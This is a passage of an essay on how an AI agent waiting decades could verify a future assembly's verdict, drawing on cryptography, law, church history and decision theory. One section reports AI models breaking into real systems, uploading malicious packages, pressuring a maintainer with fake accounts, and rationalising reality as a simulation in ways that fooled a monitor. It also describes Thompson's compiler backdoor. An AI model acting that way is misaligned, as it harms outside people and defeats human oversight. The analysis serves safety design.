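The agent may sometimes have a good reason to depart from the routine. If it talks to members while evacuating them from a fire in 2079, for example, it has to estimate whether the conversation changed any votes. It then has to do some of the forecasting that a real vote was meant to avoid, though only for the effects of its own departures.

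Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. They also note that even "asking a parent" needs a definition. The founders would similarly have to define the assembly, the routine and what counts as a departure.

### Endorsing future beliefs selectively

In *Legitimate Deliberation*, the AI researcher Abram Demski approaches the problem through an agent's trust in its own future beliefs. In his terms, Alice *endorses* Bob's beliefs if she expects that she would adopt them on learning what they are. Under the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, a rational agent should always endorse its own future beliefs. If the agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that next year it will be certain the reserve should be sold, and a 30 per cent chance that it will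 be certain of the opposite, it should be 70 per cent confident today that the reserve should be sold.

An advantage of this is that an AI that learns from people will shut down today if it can predict that they will tell it tomorrow that it should have done so. But such an AI also trusts beliefs it acquires by manipulating those people. If it can get them to approve of the manipulation afterwards, it expects to believe that the manipulation was right, so it already believes this.

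Demski therefore wants an AI to endorse each of its future beliefs only as far as it judges that belief *legitimate*. People already do this. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight doesn't adopt tonight's opinions in advance, and a court may refuse to enforce a contract someone signed while drunk. An AI that reasoned this way would give no weight to a verdict it got by manipulating the assembly or taking over its communications, so it would have no reason to do either.

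The essay lists dozens of factors that can make a conclusion more legitimate, such as a democratic process, a chance for the people affected to object, and reasoning that nobody steered towards a chosen result. Demski suspects that no simple theory covers them all and wants AI systems and people to learn together what legitimacy means. Judging the assembly's verdict this way would give the agent much more freedom than a short list of countable tests, and more ways to overrule a verdict it disliked. The idea is safer when the agent applies it to its own interference, because it knows much more about what it did to the members than about what a mining company did.

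Even then, an agent that expected an unwelcome verdict could manipulate a few members so that it could refuse the result as illegitimate. The founders would have to make sure that spoiling a vote never left the agent better off, for example by having the assembly vote again while a different machine looked after the reserve.

Demski hopes that a roughly legitimate AI would keep improving with people's help, as a ball rolls towards the bottom of a bowl. A commenter on the essay questions whether legitimacy is a stable enough target, arguing that people hold conflicting ideas of what legitimate reasoning is and that applying different ideas could lead to incompatible conclusions. There might then be several end points that an AI could move towards, instead of one.

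Suppose the agent sends every member an accurate account of what the reserve costs to maintain. One founder may see this as a duty and another as lobbying, and an agent that learned from the first founder could become steadily more active in debates. The founders can settle this dispute by writing a rule into the clause. A rule is harder to write for "what humanity concludes after reflection", because people would also have to reflect on what counts as legitimate reflection. The reply recommends using people's current ideas of legitimacy, without requiring a guarantee that every starting point leads to the same conclusion.

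### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

An agent with the right goal can still misjudge its situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find hidden data on a practice network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

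Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

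So the model could recognise signs of reality but mostly failed to while doing the task. This suggests that the agent should give the evidence about a verdict to a fresh copy that doesn't know what the agent has been doing. But the 79 per cent figure doesn't show that a fresh copy would also catch a forgery, because a copy that called everything real would have scored 100 per cent.

A second, unreleased model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It found that a security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, but still concluded that it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75 per cent of the time. Good cryptographic evidence therefore doesn't help much if the agent is willing to suppose that everything around it is simulated.

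Anthropic didn't find a single cause. It notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming they are in one when unsure. An agent trained on thousands of simulated verdicts might likewise mistake the real one for a simulation.

### Warnings that came too late

In a separate incident in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When the project's volunteer maintainer refused the code, the model created fake accounts to pressure them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

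Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with simulated responses. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into notes and continues from those. The researchers edited the notes to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they questioned the model after about four edits, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But in separate replays where they let it continue the task, it attacked every time, even with all 16 pieces of information in its notes. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

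The founders therefore need to see what the agent does with a verdict, as well as ask whether it thinks the verdict is genuine. Six of the seven models in this experiment, not just Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how models justified believing that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for instance, noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the goal of finishing the task.

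The same bias could lead a waiting agent to make both kinds of error. The agent might find reasons to dismiss a genuine verdict as a test or a trick if it demanded decades of difficult work, and to believe a forged one that let it finish its task that afternoon.

The timing of a warning made a large difference. Infobae's news report *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident. A warning placed in the model's notes beforehand cut the chance of an attack from 83 to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of replays, and clear evidence that the people were real raised this only to 5 per cent. In the earlier incident, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90 per cent of the time if it came just before the next action, but only 40 per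 cent if it came three turns earlier.

An agent that has rejected false messages for fifty years might similarly tend to reject the next message. These experiments covered only hours of attacking, so they are weak evidence about an agent that waits for decades. Still, it would be sensible to let the agent finish its current task before it examines a verdict, and to have it repeat its checks just before any step it can't undo.

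A second AI system could review the agent's decision, but it shouldn't start from the agent's own account. In the September assessment, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. It flagged about 50 per cent when that reasoning was removed.

### Disbelieving the date

A verdict from 2080 will also contain news that the agent could not have learned in training. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that denied the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it dismissed them as fakes and accused him of trying to trick it. He then realised that he had forgotten to turn on its web search. With search on, the model accepted the date and apologised.

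This is one user's anecdote about a model without its usual tools. The model's suspicion wasn't absurd, since anyone can lie about the date. It rejected evidence that somebody gave it, then accepted evidence it found through its own search. A copy of the agent that wakes in 2080 should therefore have a way to look for news itself, although a forger who controls its connection can control what it finds.

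Similar doubts appear in Anthropic's September assessment. The unreleased model wondered whether the date of June 2026 was false and the exercise was running in a sealed replica set in the future. In a later simulated test, a model saw a date in August 2026 and argued that certificates on the real internet would be from 2025. It had treated the last year it knew well as the present. A copy dormant since 2041 could make the same mistake and be off by 39 years.

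### Practice verdicts and the real one

Anthropic's newer models did better in AISI's tests. In 100 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations. The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If the agent's founders left it unchanged after 2030, it wouldn't benefit from later improvements, and any bias from its training would still be there in 2080.

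GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Another AI model was inventing them. The founders of the reserve would have the same difficulty if they tested the agent with practice verdicts, because an agent that recognised the practice could behave perfectly every time and still mishandle the real verdict.

Practice also gives the agent reason to expect that the next verdict will be an exercise. If it has seen 1,000 practice verdicts and expects one real one, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the next is another exercise. To become 99 per cent confident that a verdict is real, it needs evidence about 99,000 times as likely to appear with the real verdict as in an exercise. The founders will have made the exercises as realistic as they can, so the agent probably won't find such evidence.

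The agent doesn't need to settle this question if it always does what would be right outside an exercise. In an exercise nobody loses any land, so the possibility that the verdict is real should decide what the agent does. It still shouldn't obey every message, since a forger may be at work in the real world too. It should check the signatures, the log and the vote as carefully as if the reserve depended on them, and never skip a check or approve a sale because it thinks everything around it is probably simulated.

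## Who certifies the certifier

Every check so far relies on something the agent accepts without proof. The agent accepts the verdict because the officers signed it, their key because it matches a checkpoint, and the checkpoint because two national libraries agree on it. Each library is a *certifier*, meaning a person, body or machine that the agent trusts to confirm that a verdict is authentic. But the agent also needs a reason to trust the libraries, and that reason needs support too.

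### Endless chains and circles

The agent may trust one certifier because a second vouches for it, the second because a third does, and so on. The chain must go on forever, return to an earlier certifier, or stop at one that nobody vouches for. Ancient Greek sceptics used the same three possibilities to argue that nobody can fully justify a belief.

In practice, a chain of certifiers must either stop or form a circle, because the number of certifiers is limited. If there are 40 and each relies on another, at least one must appear twice in the first 41 steps.

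When certifiers vouch for one another in a circle, they show only that they agree. Three libraries could vouch for one another's keys, but a forger could invent three libraries that did the same. If the agent has a separate reason to trust one library, that library can vouch for the others, but then the chain stops at that library. The founders can't build a chain that proves its own trustworthiness, so they have to choose where it stops.

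### When one party controls everything the agent perceives

Suppose the mining company secretly owns the building where a copy of the agent runs, and controls its network connection, its cameras and everyone who visits. If the assembly votes to sell the reserve, the copy receives the verdict and news reports about it. If the assembly votes to keep it, the company sends the copy exactly the same verdict and reports.

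Any test the copy runs on these inputs will give the same result in both histories, or the same odds of each result if the test involves random choices. The same reasoning underlies Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's theorem about newcomers to a blockchain, but here it applies to photographs, phone calls and visitors as well as signed messages. If the copy began with a 5 per cent suspicion that someone controlled all its inputs, and a controller's inputs would look just like honest ones, its suspicion should still be 5 per cent after a thousand tests.

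The argument applies only if the company can produce everything the copy would have received in the true history. The company can't produce the officers' signatures without enough of their shares. It can still block the genuine verdict, causing a false rejection, but it also needs the key to cause a false acceptance. A secret the company doesn't have protects the copy much better than more news footage, which would help little because the company can fake it.

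The copy can't escape by asking a copy in another country for help, because the company also controls that conversation. The founders can make deception harder by placing the copies in several countries, with different owners and connections. Someone would then have to control all those places to deceive every copy. But no copy could confirm from its own inputs that the founders had done this.

### A single fixed root

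The simplest way to end the chain of certifiers is with a single trust anchor, or *root*, such as one key or one library that the founders tell the agent never to question. If someone takes over the root, they can certify a false verdict and every later check will pass. The agent also can't rely on a warning about the takeover, because it would need the root to confirm that the warning was genuine.

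The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar showed that such a failure can go unnoticed. The intruders made a false certificate for Google's websites on 10 July, and browsers accepted it for about seven weeks. Google's own browser, Chrome, finally warned a user in Iran because it had a separate list of the keys Google really used. Browsers that had only the usual list of trusted authorities could not detect the false certificate.

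### A compiler that hides its own changes

The agent also has to trust the software that does the checking. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how someone could corrupt that software without leaving any sign in the code that people read. A *compiler* is a program that translates this readable *source code* into instructions a computer can run. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so programmers used each version to build the next. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, exploited this in three steps:

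1. He changed the compiler so that when it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes whenever someone compiled it.
3. He built this compiler, installed it, and removed the changes from the source. The source now looked innocent, but every compiler that people built from it would contain both changes.

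Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used this attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The same method could make the agent's signature checker accept the company's key as well as the officers'. The founders could read every line of the checker's source in 2030 and find nothing wrong. Thompson adds that the attack would also work on lower-level programs, or on the code inside a processor, where it would be even harder to find.

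Wheeler describes a test that can expose the attack. It uses a second compiler, preferably one that different people wrote independently.

1. Use the suspect compiler to compile its own source. The result should be identical to the suspect compiler. A corrupted compiler can pass this step too, so it shows only that the process is repeatable.
2. Use the second compiler to compile the same source. This produces a new program that looks different from the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate differently, but should behave in the same way.
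3. Use the new program to compile the source once more.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler matches its source, the program from step 2 does the same job as the suspect compiler, so both should produce the same output from the same source. The suspect compiler takes no part in steps 2 and 3, so it can't insert anything during them. A mismatch means the suspect compiler contains something its source doesn't, or the testers failed to control something else, such as a date the compiler writes into its output.

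*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives a formal proof of the method and tries it on four compilers. One, a small compiler corrupted on purpose, translated an ordinary mathematical function correctly but altered a login program, and the test exposed the corruption. GCC, a large, widely used compiler, passed with a bit-for-bit match.

The test works only if neither the second compiler nor the machine that runs it contains a hidden change that affects the result in the same way. The second compiler can be slow, or even malicious in other respects. People also have to read the source, because a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, which could be harmful.

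If people use the second compiler only to check the suspect one, an attacker has to corrupt both, and testers can repeat the check with other compilers. Wheeler argues that if people instead discarded the suspect compiler and built everything with the second, an attacker would concentrate on the second. The checks don't end the regress, but they make the testers harder to deceive.

The founders should run the test before they switch the agent on, since a corrupted agent could lie about the results. If the agent is a neural network, the test would cover only the ordinary software around it, because the weights come from training rather than readable source code. Even reproducing the weights exactly in another training run wouldn't show what they do. The founders should therefore leave signature checking to a short conventional program that people can read.

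### Roots that fail together

Requiring two of the three national libraries to agree gives the agent several roots instead of one. How much this helps depends on whether the libraries would fail for different reasons. If two of them copied the officers' key from the same website, they amount to one root, and a forger who changed the website would deceive both.

Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson on programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent, perhaps because some parts of a specification are difficult for everyone.

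Wheeler argues that this doesn't undermine the compiler test, because two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying change by accident. This is convincing about accidents, but if someone deliberately corrupts all three libraries, their failures have a shared cause. Wheeler excludes the equivalent case by assuming that the second compiler is trustworthy, and the founders would have to assume the same about at least two of the libraries.

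The libraries may also become less independent after 2030. They could merge, move to countries under the same government, or let the same AI system manage their records. The agent would need another certifier to find out whether any of this had happened.

An old root is less likely to have been tampered with to target something that came later. Wheeler suggests using a second compiler much older than the suspect one, because its makers could hardly have planted a change aimed at a program that didn't exist yet. He warns that someone may have altered a downloaded copy of the old version, and prefers protected original disks or tapes. Similarly, records that the founders deposit before anyone wants the reserve are less likely to contain false entries about it, though a record from 2030 can't name the officers of 2080.

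### What officials accept as law

Lawyers meet the same regress when they ask why a law is valid. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart traces the validity of an English county council's by-law. The by-law is valid because a minister's order allowed it. The order is valid because of a statute, and the statute is valid because what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law.

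Hart called this last rule a *rule of recognition*. It exists because judges and officials use it to decide what counts as law, and no further rule makes it valid. Hart compared asking whether it is valid to asking whether the metal bar in Paris that defined the metre was the correct length.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen chose a slightly different stopping point. He traced each law back to a country's first constitution, and then to a *basic norm* that people ought to obey that constitution. Nobody enacted the basic norm. In Kelsen's view, lawyers presuppose it whenever they treat officials' orders as law and not just as threats.

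The agent's deferral clause works like a basic norm. It establishes why the assembly's decision matters, and the agent doesn't need another authority to approve the clause. But the agent still has to find out which message came from the assembly, because a basic norm doesn't identify the sender.

Hart's rule helps more, because the agent can look for signs of recognition, such as whether courts enforce the assembly's resolutions and whether banks accept its officers' signatures. A forger could invent an assembly in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to get real courts to enforce its resolutions for ten years. However, a copy of the agent that has just been started can't observe those ten years and must rely on reports that someone may have forged.

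Recognition also tends to go to whoever holds power. In October 1958 Pakistan's president cancelled the constitution and declared martial law. Within three weeks the Supreme Court, citing Kelsen, held that a successful revolution makes its own law. The court rejected this reasoning in 1972 and called a later military ruler a usurper, but by then he had been out of power for four months.

An agent that followed the courts could therefore obey an assembly the company had installed by force, once the judges accepted it. If the agent insisted on the rules of 2030, it might reject an assembly that had changed its constitution peacefully. The clause should specify which kinds of successor count.

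The split in the Church after the disputed election of 1378 shows how recognition can settle a question when the formal rules can't. A pope was supposed to call a general council, but people disagreed about who was pope. In 1409 cardinals from both sides met at Pisa, declared both popes deposed and elected a new one. The two deposed popes refused to step down, so three men now claimed to be pope.

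The Council of Constance opened in 1414, called by the Pisan pope, John XXIII, under pressure from the German king Sigismund. When John fled the next year, the council declared that its power came directly from Christ and that even a pope had to obey it in ending the split. It then deposed John. The Roman pope, Gregory XII, agreed to resign, but first his representatives read out a document calling the council in his name. This let Gregory's supporters treat the council as lawful without accepting that John had ever been pope.

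The remaining claimant, Benedict XIII, refused to resign. Sigismund persuaded the Spanish kingdoms to abandon him, and the council deposed him in 1417. That November, 23 cardinals and 30 delegates from five groups of nations elected Martin V, whom almost all of western Europe accepted.

Both councils claimed the power to remove popes, and neither could prove it had that power without relying on its own authority. Constance succeeded because it won over the people who had supported the rival popes. An agent asking in 1410 who was pope would have received three answers, depending on the country, but by 1420 the answer was the same almost everywhere. The agent could not have waited for complete agreement, though, because Benedict claimed to be pope until he died.

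### Working out the verdict again

An agent that can work out the answer itself might seem to need no certifier. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing an institution's goal as one or more minds that act as judges. When a difficult case arises, the institution starts fresh copies of these judges, which can't have drifted since they were stored because they haven't been running.

The judges still have to learn about the case, and how it is described could affect their decision. Forethought therefore suggests giving each copy a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies can advise on what later copies should hear, then compare their conclusions. Less informed copies can question better informed ones and object if their reasoning breaks a rule that the original judges never wanted broken. According to the paper, this should remove much of the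 arbitrariness, but perhaps not all of it.

Such judges could help the agent interpret its clause, for example if the assembly had merged with another body by 2080, but they couldn't discover how the members voted. If all the summaries come from the same forged report, a thousand judges may agree on the wrong answer whatever order they read the summaries in.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a more mathematical way to define a goal through someone's judgment. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a process that determines an AI's goal instead of stating the goal directly. Christiano didn't consider his formalization an adequate solution to controlling AI, but thought it was the first precise goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

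Paul-boxing has two main ideas, which Christiano summarises in *What is paul-boxing?*. The first is to put a person in a closed room, record what they see and do, and define a model of the person as the simplest one that fits the record. The second is to define the AI's goal by what that person would do in a favourable environment. In the 2012 version, this environment included unlimited computing power.

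The AI only has to reason about what this imaginary process would produce, not run it, as a commenter points out in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal. In another comment there, the goal's definition includes only a hash of the data about the person's brain. The hash identifies the data exactly, but the AI can't work out from it that the person opposes torture. Similarly, the phrase "the text with this hash" could define the verdict exactly but leave the agent unable to work out whether to sell.

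One participant argues that the process should take no input, so that the AI can't influence the imagined person. This would also protect the person from anyone in 2080 who wanted to bribe or threaten them. But the person would then know nothing about the assembly's vote.

*Implementing our considered judgment*, a later essay by Christiano, defines good answers in terms of one another. A person spends a few days on a question and can put related questions to an oracle. The oracle's answers must match what the person would say after spending a few days on them with the same oracle. A theorem guarantees that at least one consistent set of answers exists, but not that it is a good one. In one of the essay's examples, an answer persuades the person to give the same answer to every question, which is consistent but useless.

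The essay also notes that this method can't give the exact weight of Mars unless the person has enough data to work it out. Christiano doesn't think this is a serious fault, because a machine that lacks a fact can be told to do an experiment. For the waiting agent, the experiment would be to ask the assembly how it voted, and the agent would then have to authenticate the reply.

### Proofs that a computer ran a program

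A *succinct proof* lets someone who runs a long computation convince others of the result without their repeating it. In many designs, the person who runs the program encodes its steps as a polynomial, the kind of curve used in Shamir's secret sharing, and the checker tests the curve at random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, so if there are 10³⁸ points to choose from, a false curve has at most a 1 in 10³² chance of matching the correct one at a random point.

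Some designs also require trust in the people who set them up, because the setup uses a secret that would let anyone who kept it forge proofs. Those people have to destroy it. In 2016 six people each held part of this secret for the cryptocurrency Zcash, so that one honest participant would be enough to protect it. In 2018 a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash found a separate flaw that would have let a skilled forger make false proofs without any of the six parts. The company fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had used it. Other designs avoid the secret and rely mainly on hash functions.

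The officers could use such a proof to show that they had added up 150 encrypted ballots correctly and found 104 in favour, but not that members had cast those ballots. They could also prove that all the rollover statements between 2041 and 2080 had valid signatures, but a forger could produce an equally valid proof for an invented line of officers. The agent learns from these proofs only that a program turned certain inputs into a certain result. It still has to know that the inputs were genuine and the program was the right one.

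### Is a checkpoint safer than its source?

If the agent has to trust a library for a checkpoint, the cryptography may seem to add nothing. Buterin (2014), in *Proof of Stake*, reports that Bitcoin developers often make this objection. They argue that a blockchain that needs an outside source to defeat long-range attacks is no safer than that source, so people might as well use the source directly.

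*Nakamoto Consensus Requires Social Coordination and Subjectivity* quotes a similar objection from the Bitcoin developer Andrew Poelstra. He accepts that checkpoints can work, but says new users and people who have been offline must then ask friends, companies or websites which history is true. Someone could put legal pressure on those sources or attack them.

Buterin replies that people are quite good at agreeing on facts without software. On the island of Yap, for example, people used large stones as money and remembered who owned each one. Software can track far more records than people can, but it has very little social information, so a good system should need as little of that information as possible. In Buterin's proposal, people occasionally agree on a hash, and software uses it to check a huge number of transactions.

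As the objection says, a false checkpoint can defeat every check that depends on it. But using the source directly would require it to keep much more information. A 256-bit hash takes only 64 characters to write down, so people can read it over the telephone or carve it into a wall. In 1995 the timestamping company Surety began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week. One such hash can fix the contents of a log with a million entries, which no librarian could remember. Ten sources that have the same 64 characters are also much easier to find than ten with reliable copies of the whole log.

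Buterin's reply is weaker for an agent awaiting only one verdict, because a library that can vouch for the officers' key could vouch for the verdict instead. The checkpoint still has an advantage, because the library can publish the key in 2078, two years before the vote, when people have time to notice a mistake and nobody knows what the assembly will decide. The agent can also use the same key to check amendments and dissents that the library may never have seen.

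Buterin also argues that a government powerful enough to confuse people about a year-old hash could overpower a proof-of-work system or confuse people about its rules. This is plausible for a currency with millions of users, but hardly anyone may know the key of a single public reserve, so a company could spread a false one without much opposition. The founders could reduce this risk by putting the key's hash in a record that many unrelated people use, such as a national land register's public log. To replace the hash, the company would have to change a record that banks and homeowners also rely on.

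*Nakamoto Consensus Requires Social Coordination and Subjectivity* replies to Poelstra that Bitcoin users need social information too. If someone replaced the last hundred blocks, people who were online would notice and might sell their coins. A newcomer would see only the new record and a lower price, and the others couldn't prove what had happened. So proof of work doesn't remove the need for witnesses. But rewriting Bitcoin's record is much harder than inventing a line of officers, so the agent could also require the libraries' hash to appear in that record, dated before the vote.

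## Acting when authenticity stays in doubt

Even with honest libraries and a recent checkpoint, the agent can't be certain that a verdict is genuine. Suppose in 2080 it receives an order to sell the reserve and judges the order 95 per cent likely to be genuine. Whether it should obey depends on how much harm would come from obeying a fake order compared with ignoring a genuine one.

### How sure the agent has to be

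Let *p* be the probability that the verdict is genuine, *A* the loss from a false acceptance and *R* the loss from a false rejection. If the agent obeys, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*A*. If it refuses, its expected loss is *pR*. Obeying is better when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*)

If obeying a forged order and refusing a genuine one are equally harmful, the agent needs to be more than 50 per cent sure the order is genuine before it obeys. Suppose instead that selling on a forged order would lose $99 million, and refusing a genuine one would lose $1 million. The agent then needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. At 95 per cent, obeying has an expected loss of $4.95 million and refusing only $950,000, so it shouldn't sell yet.

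*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for tuberculosis without further tests. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) applies it to regulators who license drugs or power plants. Kaplow notes that the usual standard in civil courts, "more likely than not", does not account for how much harm each mistake does.

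The founders should estimate *A* and *R* themselves and write them into the clause, because a threshold set by intuition can be very different from the one their estimates imply. Health workers in Rwanda said they would start tuberculosis treatment when the probability of disease was about 52 per cent. Their own estimates of the harms implied a threshold of 3 per cent, or 12 per cent with cost and regret included. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel worse about a death they cause than about one they fail to prevent. Founders who share this feeling can choose a larger *A*, but they should do so openly.

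The right threshold also depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. If the assembly can resend its order with better evidence, a false rejection may cause a delay of only a few months. If the assembly has already dissolved, nobody can resend the order, and *R* might be $50 million instead of $1 million. The threshold then falls from 99 to 66 per cent, so a forger would like the agent to believe that the assembly has dissolved. An order to keep the reserve needs much weaker evidence than an order to sell, because the assembly can still sell land that the agent kept by mistake.

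### What a second and third witness add

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the verdict is genuine, a probability of 80 per cent. It asks a witness, such as a library that sent an observer to the vote. The witness confirms a genuine verdict with probability 0.95 and a forged one with probability 0.2. A confirmation is therefore 4.75 times as likely if the verdict is genuine, so it multiplies the odds by 4.75.

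| Confirmations | Odds, if the witnesses are independent | Probability, if independent | Probability, if one adversary controls all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% | 95% |
| 3 | 429 to 1 | 99.8% | 95% |

An agent that requires 99 per cent confidence that a verdict is genuine needs three independent confirmations. This strictness works against the assembly, because all three witnesses will confirm a genuine verdict only 86 per cent of the time. If one witness fails to confirm, the odds that the verdict is genuine fall by a factor of 16, and the agent then needs four confirmations from others to get back above 99 per cent.

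In the last column, an adversary who can make one witness confirm a forgery can make all of them do it. Once the first witness has confirmed, the second and third will too, whether or not the verdict is genuine, so their confirmations add no information.

A small risk of common control also limits what the agent can learn. Suppose the witnesses are usually independent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that whoever forged a verdict controls them all. A full set of confirmations can then be at most 20 times as likely for a genuine verdict as for a forged one. If the odds that the verdict is genuine start at 4 to 1, they can't rise above 80 to 1, or 98.8 per cent, even with a thousand witnesses. The founders would therefore gain more from adding one witness of a different kind than from adding many more libraries.

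### How forgers change the odds

The starting odds that a verdict is fake depend on how many people are trying to deceive the agent, and more will try if it controls something valuable. Banknotes show a similar pattern. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) reports that the average number of forged notes found in the United States per million in circulation was about 2 for $1 notes, 19 for $5 notes, 71 for $10 notes and 81 for $100 notes. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) suggests that forgers avoid small notes because the payoff doesn't justify the cost and the risk of prison.

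Forgers also make better fakes when they stand to gain more. Leaving aside fakes from Colombia, cheap digital printing accounted for 81 per cent of the forged $5 notes found between 1995 and 2004, but only 43 per cent of the forged $100 notes. In Quercioli and Smith's model, people check valuable notes more carefully and forgers respond with better fakes. Forgery becomes rarer again at the highest denominations. The €500 note's forgery rate was less than a tenth of the €200 note's.

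Suppose prospectors find lithium under the reserve in 2070, and the odds that an order to sell is genuine drop from 4:1 in favour to 4:1 against. Three independent confirmations would then make the agent 96 per cent confident that the order is genuine, and it would need a fourth. The founders can make forgery less attractive by limiting how much the agent may sell in a year.

Plausible timing should reassure the agent very little, because a forger also chooses when to send the order. An order to sell that arrived in 2063 would look suspicious, since the assembly isn't due to decide until 2080. A competent forger will wait for the week of the vote, or for a storm that cuts off two of the three witnesses.

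If the agent's checks are strict enough to discourage forgers, nearly every order it receives will be genuine. An agent that keeps recalculating the odds might then decide that one witness is enough, and the forgers would return. Kaplow describes a similar problem with legal rules that aim at a fixed probability, since changing the rule also changes which cases reach the court. When Canada issued coloured banknotes in the 1970s, the number of forged notes found fell by 93 to 99 per cent, but the effect was temporary, which suggests how quickly forgers can respond. The founders should therefore specify the required evidence in advance, such as three witnesses in three countries, and not let the agent relax the requirement because forgery seems rare.

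### Paying for a better check

The agent can also wait and gather more evidence. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives the rule that doctors should order another test only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

If the agent is 95 per cent sure the order is genuine, refusing it has an expected loss of $950,000. If it instead asks two more independent witnesses and obeys only if both confirm, the expected loss falls to about $290,000. Of that, $198,000 comes from forged orders that both witnesses confirm, and the rest from genuine orders that at least one fails to confirm. Asking both is worthwhile if it costs less than about $660,000, including the cost of delay. Asking only one would be worthless, because even a confirmation would leave the agent 98.9 per cent sure, still not sure enough to obey.

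Some checks are much more reliable than others but take more resources. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study systems that can accept or reject an AI's answer after a check that takes few resources, or go on to run a reliable one. They prove that the best policy sets two thresholds for the first check's score. The system accepts the answer if the score is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and runs the reliable check if the score is in between. The proof assumes that the first check is *calibrated*. For example, if it rates a set of answers 95 per cent likely to be right, 95 per cent of them are right.

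Suppose an inspector can visit the assembly and always find out the truth, at a cost of $100,000 including the delay. The agent compares this with its other options:

- Obeying without the inspector has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $99 million, which is below $100,000 only if *p* is above 99.9 per cent.
- Refusing without the inspector has an expected loss of *p* × $1 million, which is below $100,000 only if *p* is below 10 per cent.

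The agent should send the inspector when the probability that the verdict is genuine is between 10 and 99.9 per cent. Because this better check is available, the agent needs more confidence to act without it, and three confirmations are no longer enough. They leave a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $99 million, which is an expected loss of about $230,000.

A real inspector can make mistakes or take bribes, so the visit is worthwhile in a narrower range of cases. The agent's own probabilities may also be wrong. Kiyani and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts its thresholds as it handles many cases, and it sometimes uses the reliable check even when the less reliable one gives a clear result. But the agent will see only one verdict. It could practise on the assembly's routine messages, such as annual budgets, though forgers have less reason to fake those.

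If several checks are available, the agent can run them one at a time. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test of this kind, which continues until the evidence crosses an upper or a lower threshold. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) points out that using the fewest checks isn't always cheapest. For example, ten telephone calls may cost less than one expedition. If delay is the main concern, the agent may also do better to abandon a slow check and try another.

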